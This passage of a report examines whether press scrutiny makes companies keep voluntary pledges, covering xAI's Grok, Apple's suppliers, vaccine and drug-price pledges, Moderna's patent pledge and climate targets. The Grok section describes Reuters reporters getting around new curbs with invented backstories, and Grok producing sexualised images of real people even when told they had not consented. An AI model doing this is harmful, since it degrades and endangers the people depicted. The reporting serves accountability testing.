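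### Grok and photographs of real people

In December 2025 xAI let all of Grok's users generate and edit images, and people soon used it to undress women and children in photographs. Malaysia and Indonesia announced temporary bans, and other governments opened investigations. xAI first limited image editing to paying users, then on January 14, 2026, announced technical measures to stop "the Grok account" from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The wording comes from Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). The headline is broader than the promise, which names only the account that answers users on X. Grok also has its own app and website.

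Nine Reuters reporters tested Grok's new curbs, as described in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The six men and three women uploaded photographs of themselves and one another fully clothed, and asked Grok to put the subjects in sexual or humiliating poses. They invented a backstory for each picture, and often told Grok that the person had not consented, was vulnerable or had survived abuse.

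| Dates | Prompts | Sexualised images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14–16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27–28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that in 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had warned Grok that the subject was especially vulnerable, and in 17 they had said they would use the picture to degrade the person. Reuters put identical or nearly identical prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama, and all three refused every time. That comparison matters as much as the counts because it shows that a company could have done better.

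Reuters could not tell whether the fall from 82% to 67% came from a change to the model, a change of policy or chance. If nothing had changed and the two sets of prompts were equally hard, a gap that large would still appear at least one time in ten. The reporters' first batch began on the day of xAI's announcement, so they had no earlier results for comparison. They could measure how badly the restrictions worked, but not how much they had helped. X and xAI did not answer questions about what they had changed, and xAI repeatedly sent the automatic reply "Legacy Media Lies".

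The Grok account itself had stopped publicly posting sexualised images in large numbers, so xAI could argue that it had kept the literal terms of its promise. Readers and officials had understood the promise more broadly. Ofcom, the British regulator, called the restrictions "a welcome development", and Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks. A company that gets this kind of relief on the day it announces a change has less reason to complete it, which is the strongest argument for testing soon afterwards.

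Months after xAI's pledge, *WIRED* found sexualised AI-generated images of famous women among Grok users' public creations, and xAI removed the links *WIRED* had identified, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*.

Governments put more pressure on the companies than any newsroom could. Thirty-five state attorneys general wrote to xAI, California's attorney general ordered it to stop, and the European Commission opened an investigation of X on January 26. On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under their consumer protection laws. Both states relied heavily on news investigations, according to AsiaOne's *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images made with AI* (2026). Virginia calls X's January statements about its restrictions "false, deceptive or misleading", partly because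 users could still make sexualised images through the app and website. It is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation. The xAI business, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that it adjusts its protections "as abusers change tactics". It has also sued some users.

If the states win, the company will lose money because of a promise it made voluntarily. Neither suit has reached a judgment, and the European investigation was still open in early December.

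### Apple's suppliers

Apple has had a code of conduct for its suppliers since 2005. It limits the working week to 60 hours in normal circumstances, which is looser than Chinese law. In January 2012 the *New York Times* published an investigation of the Chinese factories that made iPads, where two explosions in the previous year had killed four workers. Apple had kept its promise to inspect its suppliers and had published summaries of the audits. In every year since 2007, by its own figures, more than half of the audited suppliers had broken at least one part of the code. Suppliers that broke it often kept Apple's business.

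Twelve days before the article, Apple had joined the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group that companies help to fund. Apple may have known the article was coming, but workers' groups had also been campaigning for years, particularly after a series of suicides in 2010 at Foxconn, its largest manufacturer. The association inspected three Foxconn factories and reported in March 2012 that working weeks at all three had exceeded 60 hours at busy times. Foxconn promised to meet the Chinese legal limit by July 2013. When the association checked again that year, it found that weekly hours were below 60 but many employees still worked more overtime than the law allowed.

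In December 2014 the BBC broadcast footage from undercover reporters who had taken jobs at factories run by Pegatron, another Apple supplier. One had worked 18 days in a row. Apple strongly rejected the BBC's conclusions. Conditions may have improved at Foxconn, which was under closer scrutiny, and not at Pegatron, but we can't tell from these two investigations because they covered different factories and used different methods. Undercover factory reporting is also harder to repeat than a test such as buying a Facebook ad, because a reporter can rarely get the same job on the same assembly line again.

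### Narrow fixes and untestable promises

Companies tend to fix the fault that reporters found and leave similar ones in place. Facebook stopped advertisers from excluding people by race but not by interest in Telemundo, and xAI removed the links that *WIRED* had found. Such narrow fixes suggest that the reporting caused them, and they are the main reason to vary a retest. Reporters can repeat the original settings to check whether the company did what it announced, and try a near equivalent to check whether it dealt with the underlying problem. ProPublica did both in 2017, when it added religion, disability and postcodes to its original ad.

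Test results go out of date quickly. Facebook's list of political groups changed every day, and an AI model can answer the same prompt differently an hour later. Because a single test covers only a few days, The Markup's permanent panel was more informative. It was also much more expensive and hard for a small newsroom to copy.

Published tests probably exaggerate how often companies break their promises, because a reporter who finds that everything works has little to write about. ProPublica did report in 2018 that Facebook had blocked exclusion by race, but in an article about a lawsuit over other kinds of exclusion. A newsroom that published every retest, including those that found no problems, would give companies some credit for keeping their word.

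Ethics and law limit what reporters can try. ProPublica generally forbids its reporters to impersonate anyone. It said the public interest justified advertising a fake apartment, and it deleted each ad once Facebook had approved it. The Reuters reporters used only their own photographs and did not ask for nudity, partly because American laws against AI-generated abuse might have covered such images. Reporters cannot lawfully ask a chatbot for sexual images of children to check whether it will produce them, so the most important promise is one of the hardest to test.

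Reporters could prompt Grok to see what it would draw, but they could not check many other promises this way. European law requires X to assess the risks that its service creates. The legal scholar Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports had assessed Grok, and that one had classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites leaked internal documents, reported on by the *Washington Post*, which said that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

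## Drug companies: vaccine safety, trial results, prices and patents

Reporters who cover drug companies can rarely run the kind of test that ProPublica ran on Facebook. They cannot test a vaccine themselves, and insurers and manufacturers keep the real prices of drugs secret. Reporters depend instead on documents such as trial plans, price databases and supply contracts, and on someone having a reason to produce them. Often a government produces them, which makes it hard to separate the influence of the press from that of the law.

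### The vaccine makers' pledge

In the summer of 2020 President Trump repeatedly claimed that a Covid-19 vaccine could be ready before the November election. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States, had issued a controversial emergency authorisation for hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug, and revoked it in June. Many people feared that the agency would also give in to pressure over a vaccine.

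Drug companies were still working on a joint safety pledge when the *Wall Street Journal* saw a draft, according to KFF Health News' *Rival Vaccine Makers Band Together For Safety Pledge*. On September 8 the chief executives of nine companies, including Pfizer, BioNTech, Moderna and AstraZeneca, issued the final version. They promised to apply for approval or emergency authorisation only "after demonstrating safety and efficacy through a Phase 3 clinical study", the large, late-stage trial that tests whether a vaccine works (Dyer 2020, *BMJ*).

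The wording still let a company apply before its Phase 3 trial had ended, as RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, pointed out. Such trials include planned early looks at the results, so a company might apply after a promising one and still claim to have kept its word. To judge that risk, outsiders needed each trial's protocol, which sets when the researchers look at the data and what counts as success, but the companies had not published the protocols.

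Demands for the protocols grew quickly. AstraZeneca paused its trial after a volunteer fell ill, and on September 13 the *New York Times* reported scientists' alarm at how little the companies were disclosing. On September 17 Moderna published its protocol, and Pfizer followed within hours, according to Citeline's *Coronavirus Update*. AstraZeneca promised to do the same.

Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, told Endpoints News' *Covid-19 roundup* that publishing its trial protocol was "usually not what industry does" but that scientists, doctors and the media needed to understand how the company was developing the vaccine. Pfizer also said that it did not normally release protocols, according to The New Daily's *Moderna and Pfizer reveal their blueprints for coronavirus vaccine trials* (2020). No rule required either company to publish before the trials had produced results, so pressure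 from scientists and reporters is probably why they did. The companies' statements don't show which group mattered more, and the *Times* story consisted largely of scientists' complaints. Pfizer's speed also suggests that it did not want to look more secretive than Moderna.

Moderna gave up little by publishing the document, however. Tal Zaks, the company's chief medical officer, said he did not think it disclosed much that the company had not already discussed.

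Press scrutiny explains much less of why the companies kept the pledge itself. They could not sell a vaccine in the United States without FDA authorisation, and in October the agency told developers that it expected a median of at least two months of follow-up after the last dose. Pfizer's protocol had allowed a first analysis after only 32 cases of Covid-19. On November 9 the company announced that it had dropped that analysis after talking to the FDA, and that its first results came from 94 cases. It applied for authorisation on November 20, and Moderna applied ten days later. In the deterrence formula, the FDA had removed most of the gain from breaking the pledge, because a company that applied too early could expect a refusal.

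The companies wrote the pledge in case the FDA gave in to the president and only their own restraint could keep an untested vaccine from the public. The FDA didn't give in, so this episode doesn't show whether the companies would have kept the pledge without a strict regulator.

### Unreported trial results

If a company publishes only its successful trials, doctors will think its drug is better than it is. In July 2013 the main American and European drug industry associations published joint principles on sharing trial data, in which they also reaffirmed their members' commitment to publish results. A 2007 American law already required the companies or institutions responsible for many trials to post the results in a federal database.

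In December 2015 STAT, a health news site, reported that sponsors of clinical trials were widely ignoring the law on reporting results. The Open Notebook's *Storygram* (2017) reprints the article, in which the reporter Charles Piller accused Stanford University, the Memorial Sloan Kettering cancer centre and other prestigious institutions of flagrant violations. According to WHYY's *The failure to report results of clinical trials could hurt you*, Stanford had failed to post 68% of its results, and drug companies were also failing to post theirs. The FDA could have imposed heavy fines but had not imposed any.

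An unenforced law works much like a voluntary pledge, so this case shows what publicity can do when there is a clear duty but no penalty for ignoring it. STAT repeated its count about two years later and found that reporting had improved, particularly at universities and medical centres. These institutions recruit volunteers and compete for staff, so bad press may have embarrassed them into reporting more. They may also have been preparing for a new federal rule. In 2017 the rule clarified what sponsors had to report and the penalties for not reporting, and it took full effect on January 18, 2018.

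Piller later repeated his count at *Science* magazine. He found that, two years after the rule took full effect, many sponsors still ignored it and officials were not enforcing it (*Science*, 2020). If fear of the rule had driven the earlier improvement, that fear had little basis. Publicity had not brought all sponsors into compliance either.

A group at the University of Oxford has since automated the count with a public website that uses the federal database to list overdue trials by sponsor and add up the fines the government could have collected. Unlike a newspaper article, the list changes when sponsors catch up, because posting a trial's results removes that trial. But the website works only because a law created both the database and the deadline. The 2013 principles alone would have produced very little data for it to use.

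### Allergan's limit on price rises

In the summer of 2016 Americans were angry about the price of the EpiPen, an injector for severe allergic reactions sold by Mylan. In September Brent Saunders, the chief executive of another drug company, Allergan, published what he called a "social contract" with patients. He promised that Allergan would raise the price of a branded drug no more than once a year, and by a single-digit percentage. The single-digit limit applied to list prices, which are the published prices before rebates and discounts. The full wording, given in Pharmafile, also covered the overall cost of the company's drugs after those reductions.

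Reporters could check that limit every January, because commercial databases record changes in list prices. They did so for several years running:

| Round of increases | Drugs | Rise in list price |
|---|---|---|
| First after the pledge | 9 | Single digits |
| January 2018 | 18 | 9.5% |
| January 2019 | 51 | 9.5% on 27 drugs, 4.9% on 24 |
| January 2020 | 27 | 5% on 25 drugs, 2–3% on two |

According to these reports, Allergan kept its promise but raised prices by nearly as much as the promise allowed. A drug whose price rose 9.5% a year for three years would end up 31% more expensive, while general prices would rise by about 7% over the same period at the inflation rate of late 2018. In January 2019 Allergan was "setting the pace" for the whole industry, according to *January's first drug price hikes average 6.3%* in Becker's Hospital Review.

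Even so, the limit meant something. Celgene, which had made no such promise, raised the price of its cancer drug Revlimid by 19.8% in 2017, according to Fierce Pharma's *Allergan, Teva and others start 2018 with price hikes*. An analyst quoted by Reuters reporter Erman thought that price rises in 2017 and 2018 were somewhat more constrained than before.

Allergan said that its net prices, after discounts, would rise by only 2 to 3% in 2018. Net prices matter more to most insurers than list prices because they are closer to what is actually paid, but they are harder to check, and reporters had to take the company's word for the figure. The same is true of Merck's promise not to raise its net American prices by more than inflation, which the company cited when it increased prices in January 2020, according to The Rheumatologist.

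Allergan's price increases were smaller in 2020, a year after the unflattering coverage. The press may have had an effect, but AbbVie was then buying Allergan for more than $60 billion, and a company awaiting approval for a takeover has other reasons to avoid attention.

### Pfizer's six-month freeze

Pfizer had made no pricing pledge when it raised the prices of about 100 drugs on July 1, 2018. The *Financial Times* reported the increases, and on July 9 President Trump wrote on Twitter that Pfizer and others "should be ashamed", adding "We will respond!" The next day, after its chief executive spoke to the president, Pfizer said it would reverse the increases.

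Pfizer had promised to hold its prices until the president's plan for lowering drug costs took effect or the year ended, whichever came first, as BioPharma Dive noted at the time. In the *Los Angeles Times*, Hiltzik (2018) predicted that the increases would return after the November midterm elections, once the president had enjoyed the credit. In mid-November Pfizer announced increases on 41 drugs, about a tenth of its range, starting January 15. Most were 5%, according to *Months After Trump Scolded Pfizer About Raising Drug Prices, It's Raising Prices* (Kelleher, 2018).

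Pfizer kept its pledge. The *Financial Times* story probably started these events, but the company gave way to a president who was threatening action, and very few companies that break a promise will face such a threat. Other drug makers also promised that summer not to raise prices for the rest of 2018, and those promises expired on the same day. In December, Reuters reported that 28 companies had told California of coming increases, according to Fierce Pharma's *Pharma raises prices to ring in 2019*. Reporters could learn of the increases in advance because a new state law required 60 days' notice of larger ones.

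By January 2, 2019, three dozen companies were raising prices on more than 250 drugs by an average of about 6.3%. The increases were fewer and smaller than in 2017, which Kelleher (2019) linked to pressure from the president and consumer groups. That may be right, although California's notice law and the threat of federal regulation also pressed companies to limit increases.

An older episode supports the idea that fear of regulation restrains drug prices. Ellison and Wolfram (2006), in *Coordinating on lower prices*, studied the early 1990s, when the Clinton administration was planning to reform American health care. Drug price growth fell from three times the rate of inflation to almost exactly that rate by 1993, according to The Incidental Economist's summary of the study. Ellison and Wolfram ranked companies by how much they stood to lose from price regulation. Those with the most to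 lose were more likely to act to forestall it, notably by settling on the same percentage increase in 1993. Bad publicity alone would not explain as well why the response followed exposure to regulation so closely, though the most exposed companies may also have had the worst press.

Drug companies could not simply make a joint pledge to restrain prices, as they had on vaccine safety. When their trade association proposed a collective programme to limit price increases, the Department of Justice replied that competitors may not agree on prices, even to keep them down, although each company may announce its own limit. A company that promises to restrain its prices therefore has no assurance that its rivals will follow.

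Penalties are associated with smaller drug price increases. When a drug's price rises faster than inflation, its maker must pay back the excess on sales to Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes. *Association Between the Percentage of US Drug Sales Subject to Inflation Penalties* (Dickson, 2020) examined 606 branded drugs between 2013 and 2017 and found that prices rose less for drugs with a growing share of sales subject to these penalties. This is a correlation, and drugs that sell mainly to Medicaid patients may differ in other ways, but nobody has comparable evidence for as many drugs under voluntary limits.

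Newer price promises have been harder to track. Starting in September 2025, Pfizer and other large companies signed agreements with the Trump administration to lower some American prices in return for tariff relief. Reuters still counted several hundred drugs, including some of Pfizer's, with list-price increases planned for January 2026. Those increases did not necessarily break the agreements, which mostly covered other prices, and the parties kept many of the terms confidential.

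### AstraZeneca and the end of the pandemic

AstraZeneca, which developed its Covid-19 vaccine with the University of Oxford, promised repeatedly in 2020 not to profit from it "during the pandemic", but did not say publicly how it would decide when the pandemic was over. The *Financial Times* found an end date in the company's contract with Fiocruz, a Brazilian manufacturer. The "Pandemic Period" would end on July 1, 2021, unless AstraZeneca considered in good faith that it should last longer, according to The Hill's *AstraZeneca's no-profit pledge for vaccine has expiration date*.

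The story was original reporting, the kind that Miller found gave investors new information. No test or public database could have supplied the same information. Doctors Without Borders used the story to demand that AstraZeneca publish all its vaccine agreements, and warned that the company could raise its prices while people were still dying.

No announcement came in July 2021. In November, AstraZeneca said it would move to "modest profitability" as new orders came in, while still delivering hundreds of millions of doses at no profit under existing agreements, Fortune (2021) reported. Low-income countries would continue to pay cost price, as the company's agreement with Oxford required.

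AstraZeneca kept its promise for about four months past the contract's default date. The story may have made the earlier date too embarrassing to use, but it is just as possible that the company saw the Delta variant spreading in the summer of 2021 and thought nobody would believe the pandemic had ended. The terms for the poorest countries lasted longest, and those were in a contract with a partner that could insist on them.

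The change looked like a retreat to people who knew only the public promise, because the World Health Organization (WHO) did not end the Covid-19 emergency until May 2023. However, the Fiocruz contract appears to have given the company this option from the start.

### Moderna's patent pledge in court

On October 8, 2020, Moderna announced that "while the pandemic continues", it would not enforce its Covid-19 patents against companies making vaccines to fight the pandemic. It updated the pledge on March 7, 2022, saying it would never enforce the patents against vaccines made solely for 92 low- and middle-income countries but expected companies elsewhere to respect its intellectual property. That August it sued Pfizer and BioNTech in the United States, and later brought claims in several European countries.

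Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the pledge protected them until the WHO ended the emergency on May 5, 2023. In *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024), Mr Justice Richards of the High Court in London gave a detailed ruling on what the pledge meant. Such rulings on voluntary pledges are very rare.

Moderna first argued that its pledge had never covered Pfizer, because Pfizer was already developing a vaccine with what it believed was its own technology. The judge disagreed because Moderna had addressed the pledge to everyone "making vaccines intended to combat the pandemic" and excluded nobody.

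The two sides also disagreed about when the pandemic had ended. Moderna argued that it ended country by country, as vaccine supply stopped being a problem. It said the pandemic was over in Britain by July 2021, when vaccination centres were throwing doses away. The judge thought that a pandemic ending country by country was a contradiction in terms. But the pledge did not mention the WHO's emergency, on which Pfizer relied, and he concluded that it gave no clear way to fix the date. He would have preferred Pfizer's interpretation if he had to choose.

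In the end the judge did not have to choose, because Moderna had published the pledge as a press release with the standard warning that American companies attach to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. According to the warning, "forward-looking statements", expressly including those about enforcing patents, were "neither promises nor guarantees". The judge accepted that this was largely boilerplate, but held that a reasonable reader would still take it to mean that Moderna could change its mind.

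No contract prevented Moderna from withdrawing the pledge either, because Moderna had made no offer in the legal sense and Pfizer had given nothing in return. Pfizer also accepted that it had not relied on the pledge when it made its vaccine, so it could not use the usual route for enforcing a one-sided promise. The judge therefore found that Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent under the pledge from October 8, 2020 to March 7, 2022, but not after Moderna withdrew it.

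The press had a small part in the dispute. Pfizer argued that the 2022 update was too unclear to count as a withdrawal. The judge found its meaning plain and pointed to a *Wall Street Journal* article published the same day, which reported that Moderna was preparing to enforce its patents in richer countries. The article stated Moderna's position more plainly than the update had, which helped the company show two years later that it had given notice. There is no sign that the coverage made Moderna reconsider.

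*Moderna's U.K. Vaccine Patent Pledge Cut Short by Boilerplate* (Contreras, 2024) argues that the judge gave the warning far too much weight. Contreras, a law professor who studies patent pledges, thinks the pledge should have lasted until May 2023, 14 months longer. He also thinks Pfizer could have shown that it relied on the pledge, because it would have priced its vaccine differently had it expected to owe Moderna a royalty. His larger worry is that patent pledges, which companies in telecommunications, computing and other industries depend on, lose their value if a company can cancel them at will. The judge reasoned that a manufacturer needing certainty could have used the pledge as an invitation to ask Moderna for a proper contract.

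A German court also dated the end of Moderna's permission to March 7, 2022. In March 2025 the Landgericht Düsseldorf's *Patentkammer gibt Klage von Moderna gegen Pfizer/BioNTech statt* (2025) announced that Moderna had revoked it through a press release that day and that Pfizer and BioNTech owed damages, though they could appeal. In August 2025 the English Court of Appeal upheld one of Moderna's patents, according to Goodwin's *UK Court of Appeal Upholds Moderna mRNA Patent Against Pfizer/BioNTech* (2025), but that appeal concerned the patent's validity, not the pledge. No American court has ruled on the pledge in this dispute. The judge in the American case paused it in April 2024 while the patent office reviewed two of the patents, and it was still on hold in mid-2026, according to Big Molecule Watch's *Vaccine Patent Litigation*.

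Moderna did not seek damages in Britain for anything Pfizer did before March 2022, so in that respect it kept its pledge while it lasted. It then replaced the pledge with a permanent one for poor countries that was no use to its main competitor, which counts as rewriting the pledge under the report's categories.

The nine vaccine makers had tied their safety pledge to a type of trial that regulators define and inspect, but AstraZeneca and Moderna tied their pledges on prices and patents to the end of the pandemic, which they would judge for themselves. Either company could have promised to wait until the WHO ended the emergency it had declared in January 2020. Moderna would still have had its disclaimer, but a reporter could have called its lawsuit a broken promise without first having to argue about when a pandemic ends.

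## Climate pledges withdrawn under press attention

Reporters overlooked almost every company that missed or dropped a 2020 climate target, so we can learn little from those cases about the effect of press attention. BP's retreat from its promise to produce less oil made headlines twice. The collapse of the banking industry's climate alliance and an investigation of the carbon credits behind many "carbon neutral" labels were also widely reported. None of this coverage brought a pledge back, and in two of the cases someone with more power over the companies than the press opposed the pledges.

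### BP's promise to produce less oil

In August 2020 the British oil company BP announced that its oil and gas production would fall by 40% by 2030 "through active portfolio management" (BP, *From International Oil Company to Integrated Energy Company*, 2020). It also promised not to explore in new countries. Portfolio management includes selling oilfields, which lowers BP's output but not necessarily the world's, because the buyer can keep pumping. The chief executive, Bernard Looney, was less definite in a note to staff on BP's website, writing, "We expect production to be around 40% lower".

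Still, the pledge included a numerical target and a date, and campaigners valued it. Mark van Baal runs Follow This, a group that files climate resolutions at oil companies' shareholder meetings. He says Looney persuaded him in late 2019 to withdraw a resolution by saying he wanted them to work together on climate action. Walt (2023), in *BP vowed to help set the oil and gas industry on a greener path*, recalls that van Baal then praised BP as the first oil major "to walk the walk".

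BP changed the target twice. The targets below are in millions of barrels of oil equivalent a day, and the comparisons with 2019 are approximate.

| Announced | Aim for 2030 | Compared with 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | about 1.6 | 40% lower |
| February 2023 | 2.0 | 25% lower |
| February 2025 | 2.3–2.5 | 5–15% lower |

No reporter had to uncover either change. BP announced the first on the day it reported the largest annual profit in its history, and reporters covered the two together, as in the BBC's *BP scales back climate targets as profits hit record*. Looney argued that the war in Ukraine and rising inflation had shown how much the world needed steady supplies of oil and gas. Van Baal told Walt that BP's managers were "back in their comfort zone". BP's output rose in 2022, while the 40% cut was still the official aim, and again in 2023, according to S&P Global (2024).

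RTÉ's *BP makes record profit in 2022, boosts oil spending* reported that BP's shares rose 5.4% that afternoon. The rise may not have been a reward for the walk-back, because BP had also raised its dividend by 10% and announced a $2.75 billion share buyback. The longer record is a better guide to what investors disliked. Since Looney had taken over, BP's shares had stayed roughly flat while Shell's gained 17% and Exxon's nearly 80%. Many investors still backed his strategy, which may explain why BP only partly retreated from it in 2023.

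By early 2025 Elliott Investment Management, an American fund that buys stakes in companies and presses for changes, had built up a 5% stake in BP. Reuters' *BP cuts renewable investment and boosts oil and gas in strategy shift* (2025) describes growing pressure on the company. On February 26 Looney's successor, Murray Auchincloss, announced that BP would increase spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned investment in cleaner energy by over $5 billion a year. BP's *Growing shareholder value* (2025) declares all previous aims and targets "retired", and a footnote says these include everything first announced on August 4, 2020. AFP's *BP ditches climate targets in pivot back to oil and gas* (2025) reports that Auchincloss told investors BP had gone "too far, too fast".

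BP's shares fell 1.4% that day although the London market rose, as a Guardian columnist pointed out. Investors may have wanted more, or they may have already expected the change, since City AM's *BP ramps up fossil fuel spending and rows back on green targets* noted that the price had been rising beforehand. One day's share price is weak evidence of what investors wanted. Elliott's campaign is stronger evidence, because Elliott had been urging BP to invest more in oil and gas before BP agreed to do so.

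BP kept its promise to cut emissions from its own operations by 20% by 2025, having cut them by about 38% since 2019. But most of the emissions from oil and gas come from customers burning them. For the energy it sells, BP now aims to cut carbon intensity, or emissions per unit of energy, by 8–10% by 2030, according to GreentechLead. Carbon intensity can fall while total emissions rise.

### Rainforest credits and "carbon neutral" products

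A carbon credit is a certificate for one ton of carbon dioxide that a project has removed from the atmosphere or kept out of it. A company can buy credits to offset its own emissions and then call a flight or a bottle of water carbon neutral. Many credits come from projects that protect rainforest, and the number a project can sell depends on a forecast:

forest saved = forecast loss without the project − actual loss

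In a fictional example, a project's developers forecast that loggers would clear 500 hectares without the project. Loggers clear 75, so the developers sell credits for the other 425. If loggers would really have cleared only 100 without the project, it saved 25 hectares, and about 94% of the credits represent no avoided clearing.

On January 18, 2023, the *Guardian* reported that more than 90% of the rainforest carbon credits approved by Verra, the leading certifier, probably represented no real carbon reduction (Greenfield 2023, *Over 90% of Rainforest Carbon Offsets By Top Provider Worthless*). The newspaper had spent nine months analysing scientific studies of Verra's projects with the German weekly *Die Zeit* and SourceMaterial, a non-profit newsroom. One analysis, from the University of Cambridge, found that projects had overstated the threat to forests by about 400% on average, according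 to *Carbon Offsetting*, a summary by the British newspapers' trade body, the News Media Association. The *Guardian* also visited a flagship project in Peru and found evidence of forced evictions.

Verra replied thirteen days later with *Patently Unreliable* (2023), which accuses the *Guardian* of "numerous inaccuracies and distortions" and criticizes two of the three studies behind the story. Those studies estimated what would have happened to each forest by looking at similar land without a project, and Verra objected that this missed local causes of deforestation. Nobody can observe how much forest would have been lost without the projects, so no measurement can settle the argument, and the exact figure of 90% deserves some caution. But a comparison with similar land seems a better guide than a project owner's forecast, because owners sell more credits if they forecast more deforestation,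 and Verra earns fees on the credits it issues.

Several large companies have since moved away from carbon-neutral claims. NewClimate Institute, a German research group that assesses corporate climate plans, lists Nestlé, Danone, Nike, Stellantis and Volvo Group, and adds that EasyJet and Gucci now set targets for cutting emissions. The investigation had named Gucci as a buyer of Verra's rainforest credits. But EasyJet announced its change in September 2022, four months before the story, so the investigation cannot explain every case. New European rules were also on the way. Since September 2026 they have forbidden companies to call a product carbon neutral because of offsets, so a company that dropped the label in 2023 would soon have had to drop it anyway.

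The claims changed, but it is much less clear that emissions did. Some companies replaced their claims with better promises. Danone stopped calling brands such as Evian carbon neutral and pledged to cut methane emissions from fresh milk by 30% by 2030, a target reporters can check. NewClimate Institute found that the median emissions cut promised by the companies it assesses, including emissions from their suppliers and customers, rose from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024. These are still only targets, and NewClimate Institute (2025) found that none of the 20 multinationals it assessed had credibly committed to changing its core business in line with limiting warming to 1.5°C.

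These withdrawals also differ in kind from BP's. BP dropped a plan to cut its output, while Danone dropped a description of its products that was probably false. A scorecard that counted every withdrawn climate statement as a walk-back would penalise companies for correcting false claims.

### The banks' alliance

In 2021 banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under a United Nations programme, aiming to bring the emissions from their loans and investments to net zero by 2050. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). Banks began leaving in late 2024, after Donald Trump won the American presidential election on a promise of more drilling. The alliance gave its members more flexibility in April 2025, according to Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025). In August it asked the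 remaining members to vote on turning it into a source of guidance with no members. They agreed, and it closed on October 3.

Journalists covered the departures closely, but the pressure that mattered came from politicians. Some American lawmakers alleged that membership breached antitrust law, according to Insurance Journal's *Net-Zero Banking Alliance Folds After Mass Exodus by Members* (2025). In the deterrence formula, formal enforcement is a penalty for breaking a pledge, but here banks risked it by keeping theirs. Antitrust law had also been an obstacle to the drug companies' joint limit on price rises.

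A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own targets, and most of the largest American banks did. Wells Fargo dropped both its 2050 goal and its 2030 targets, but the other five kept theirs, according to the Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigns against fossil-fuel lending, considers those targets too weak. News that a bank had left was therefore better evidence of its politics than of its lending. Trellis' *Net Zero Banking Alliance folds, marking a new phase for climate finance* (2025) reported that some observers even saw a tilt towards clean-energy finance as the alliance folded.

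The equivalent alliance for asset managers survived by loosening its membership requirements. It suspended its work in January 2025, after BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left. In October it stopped requiring members to commit to net zero by 2050, citing "jurisdictional realities", according to Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025).

### Amazon's Shipment Zero

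Amazon abandoned a climate pledge quietly, whereas BP and the banks had retreated in public. In 2019 it announced Shipment Zero, a goal of making half of its shipments net-zero carbon by 2030, in a blog post that included the line "We'll keep you posted as we work towards achieving Shipment Zero". It later dropped the goal and deleted the post, though the Internet Archive kept a copy. In May 2023 the investigative reporter Will Evans got the company to admit this, according to Business Insider. The year before, Evans had reported that Amazon drastically undercounted its carbon footprint.

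Amazon's *Update Regarding Shipment Zero* explains that it "no longer made sense" to have a separate goal for one part of the business, because the company's later Climate Pledge covered all its operations. The broader pledge is a weaker replacement because its deadline for net zero is 2040, whereas customers could have checked the Shipment Zero goal in 2030.

Six days after the story, hundreds of Amazon's office workers walked out in Seattle. Fortune (2023) had reported the planned walkout the day before Evans's story came out, and the organisers' main complaints were an order to return to the office and recent layoffs. The story gave them another grievance. A staff group, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, condemned the company for dropping Shipment Zero, and one worker gave that as the reason for joining, according to the Labor Network for Sustainability. Amazon did not restore the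 goal.

In July 2026 Amazon renewed its 2040 net-zero pledge, although its emissions had risen 16% in a year and 58% since 2019. Much of the latest increase came from building data centres and other facilities, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays ‘stubborn’ on net-zero pledge*. Emissions per item shipped had fallen 39% since 2019, which suggests progress on deliveries. Stand.earth, a campaign group, estimates that emissions from Amazon's delivery vans nearly tripled between 2019 and 2023. Both figures can be true if Amazon delivers far more parcels. Amazon's 2019 promise concerned the share of shipments that are net-zero, which neither figure measures.

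Other vanished targets are hard to find. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* found one at Finnair, which promised in 2017 to cut its emissions intensity by about 17% by 2020, then left the target out of its 2020 financial statements and set new ones for 2025 and 2045. Shirley Lu, who helped count the vanished 2020 targets, said the researchers' agreement with CDP prevents them from naming the companies. CDP has also removed a search page that let the public see a few companies' answers, so reporters now have to compare old and new company reports one at a time.

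### Greenhushing

Companies can avoid this kind of story by never publishing a target. "Greenhushing" means saying less about climate goals, usually to escape criticism, and the main evidence for it comes from South Pole, a Swiss climate consultancy. Its 2022 survey of 1,200 large companies with net-zero goals found that 23% did not plan to publicise their science-based targets (Carrier Management, 2022). South Pole suggested media scrutiny, campaigners' criticism and the threat of lawsuits as possible reasons, but this was its own interpretation (Ecotextile News).

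The *New Statesman* misreported a figure from South Pole's next survey, of 1,400 companies. It wrote that 58% of surveyed companies planned to say less in public about their progress, but South Pole (2024) had given 58% as the share among only those companies that found communicating as difficult as before or more so. The *New Statesman* also reported that 44% of companies found it more difficult. If that is right, the share of all surveyed companies planning to say less could be as low as a quarter.

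Nobody checked the survey answers against what the companies later published. South Pole also develops carbon offsets and advises companies on their climate plans, so its business suffers if companies decide that climate claims are too risky to make, and it benefits if people blame critics for the silence. NewClimate Institute, which criticises the surveys, found no sign of greenhushing in the more than 70 corporate strategies it has analysed since 2022. It thinks companies are mostly retracting claims they could not support. But it campaigns for stricter rules, so it would rather not find that scrutiny makes companies go quiet. Its sample also consists of large companies with published strategies, which makes it a poor place to look for greenhushing.

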